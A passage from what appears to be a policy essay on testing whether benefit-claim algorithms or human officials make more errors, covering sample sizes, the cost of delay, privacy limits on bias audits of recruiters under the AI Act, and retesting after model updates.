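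The test would have to separate mistakes from deliberate exceptions, such as accepting a late claim from someone who was in hospital. Officials could record whether they were correcting a factual mistake or departing from a rule. The panel could then judge whether they had the authority to do so and treated similar claimants alike.

Such a test needs many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 14% and 9% in group B at the usual 5% significance level, the office would need about 630 eligible claimants from that group for each arrangement. If 300 of every 1,000 claims came from eligible members of group B, each arrangement would need about 2,100 claims. If only 60 did, each would need more than 10,000. Giving the same claims to both officials and the program would reduce the number needed, but many local agencies would still have too few.

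Delay can also cause errors. An office that decides 10,000 claims a year would make 500 more errors by leaving officials in charge for another year than by adopting the program immediately. But the office doesn't know this before the test, and if the program would have made 200 errors per 1,000 claims, the same delay would have prevented 500 errors. The office could limit the harm from delay by introducing the program for a randomly chosen share of claims and comparing results, although some claimants would object to having their procedure decided by lottery.

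When no panel can establish the right answer, as with jailed defendants, an agency could publish the limits of its evidence instead of a single score. A law that counted only measurable errors might push organisations towards goals that are easy to measure.

Testing recruiters for bias raises the same privacy problem as testing an algorithm. To compare how recruiters treat ethnic groups, an employer needs to know or infer applicants' ethnicity, which European law treats as sensitive data. The AI Act gives limited permission to use such data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but it was not written for auditing human recruiters. An employer could use fictitious applications to avoid using real applicants' data. Staff might still fear that the employer would use the results to discipline them, particularly when the samples are too small to judge anyone individually.

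The results would also go out of date. A developer may update a language model several times a year, and reviewers may become careless once they are used to it. A full test after every change would be expensive, but without any retesting, organisations could use an old result to defend a bad system. Lawmakers could require a new test when the system or the reviewer's task changes substantially, with smaller checks in between. If hundreds of councils or banks use the same program, a regulator could organise one large test, and each council or bank could then check whether its own reviewers perform about as well as those in the test.
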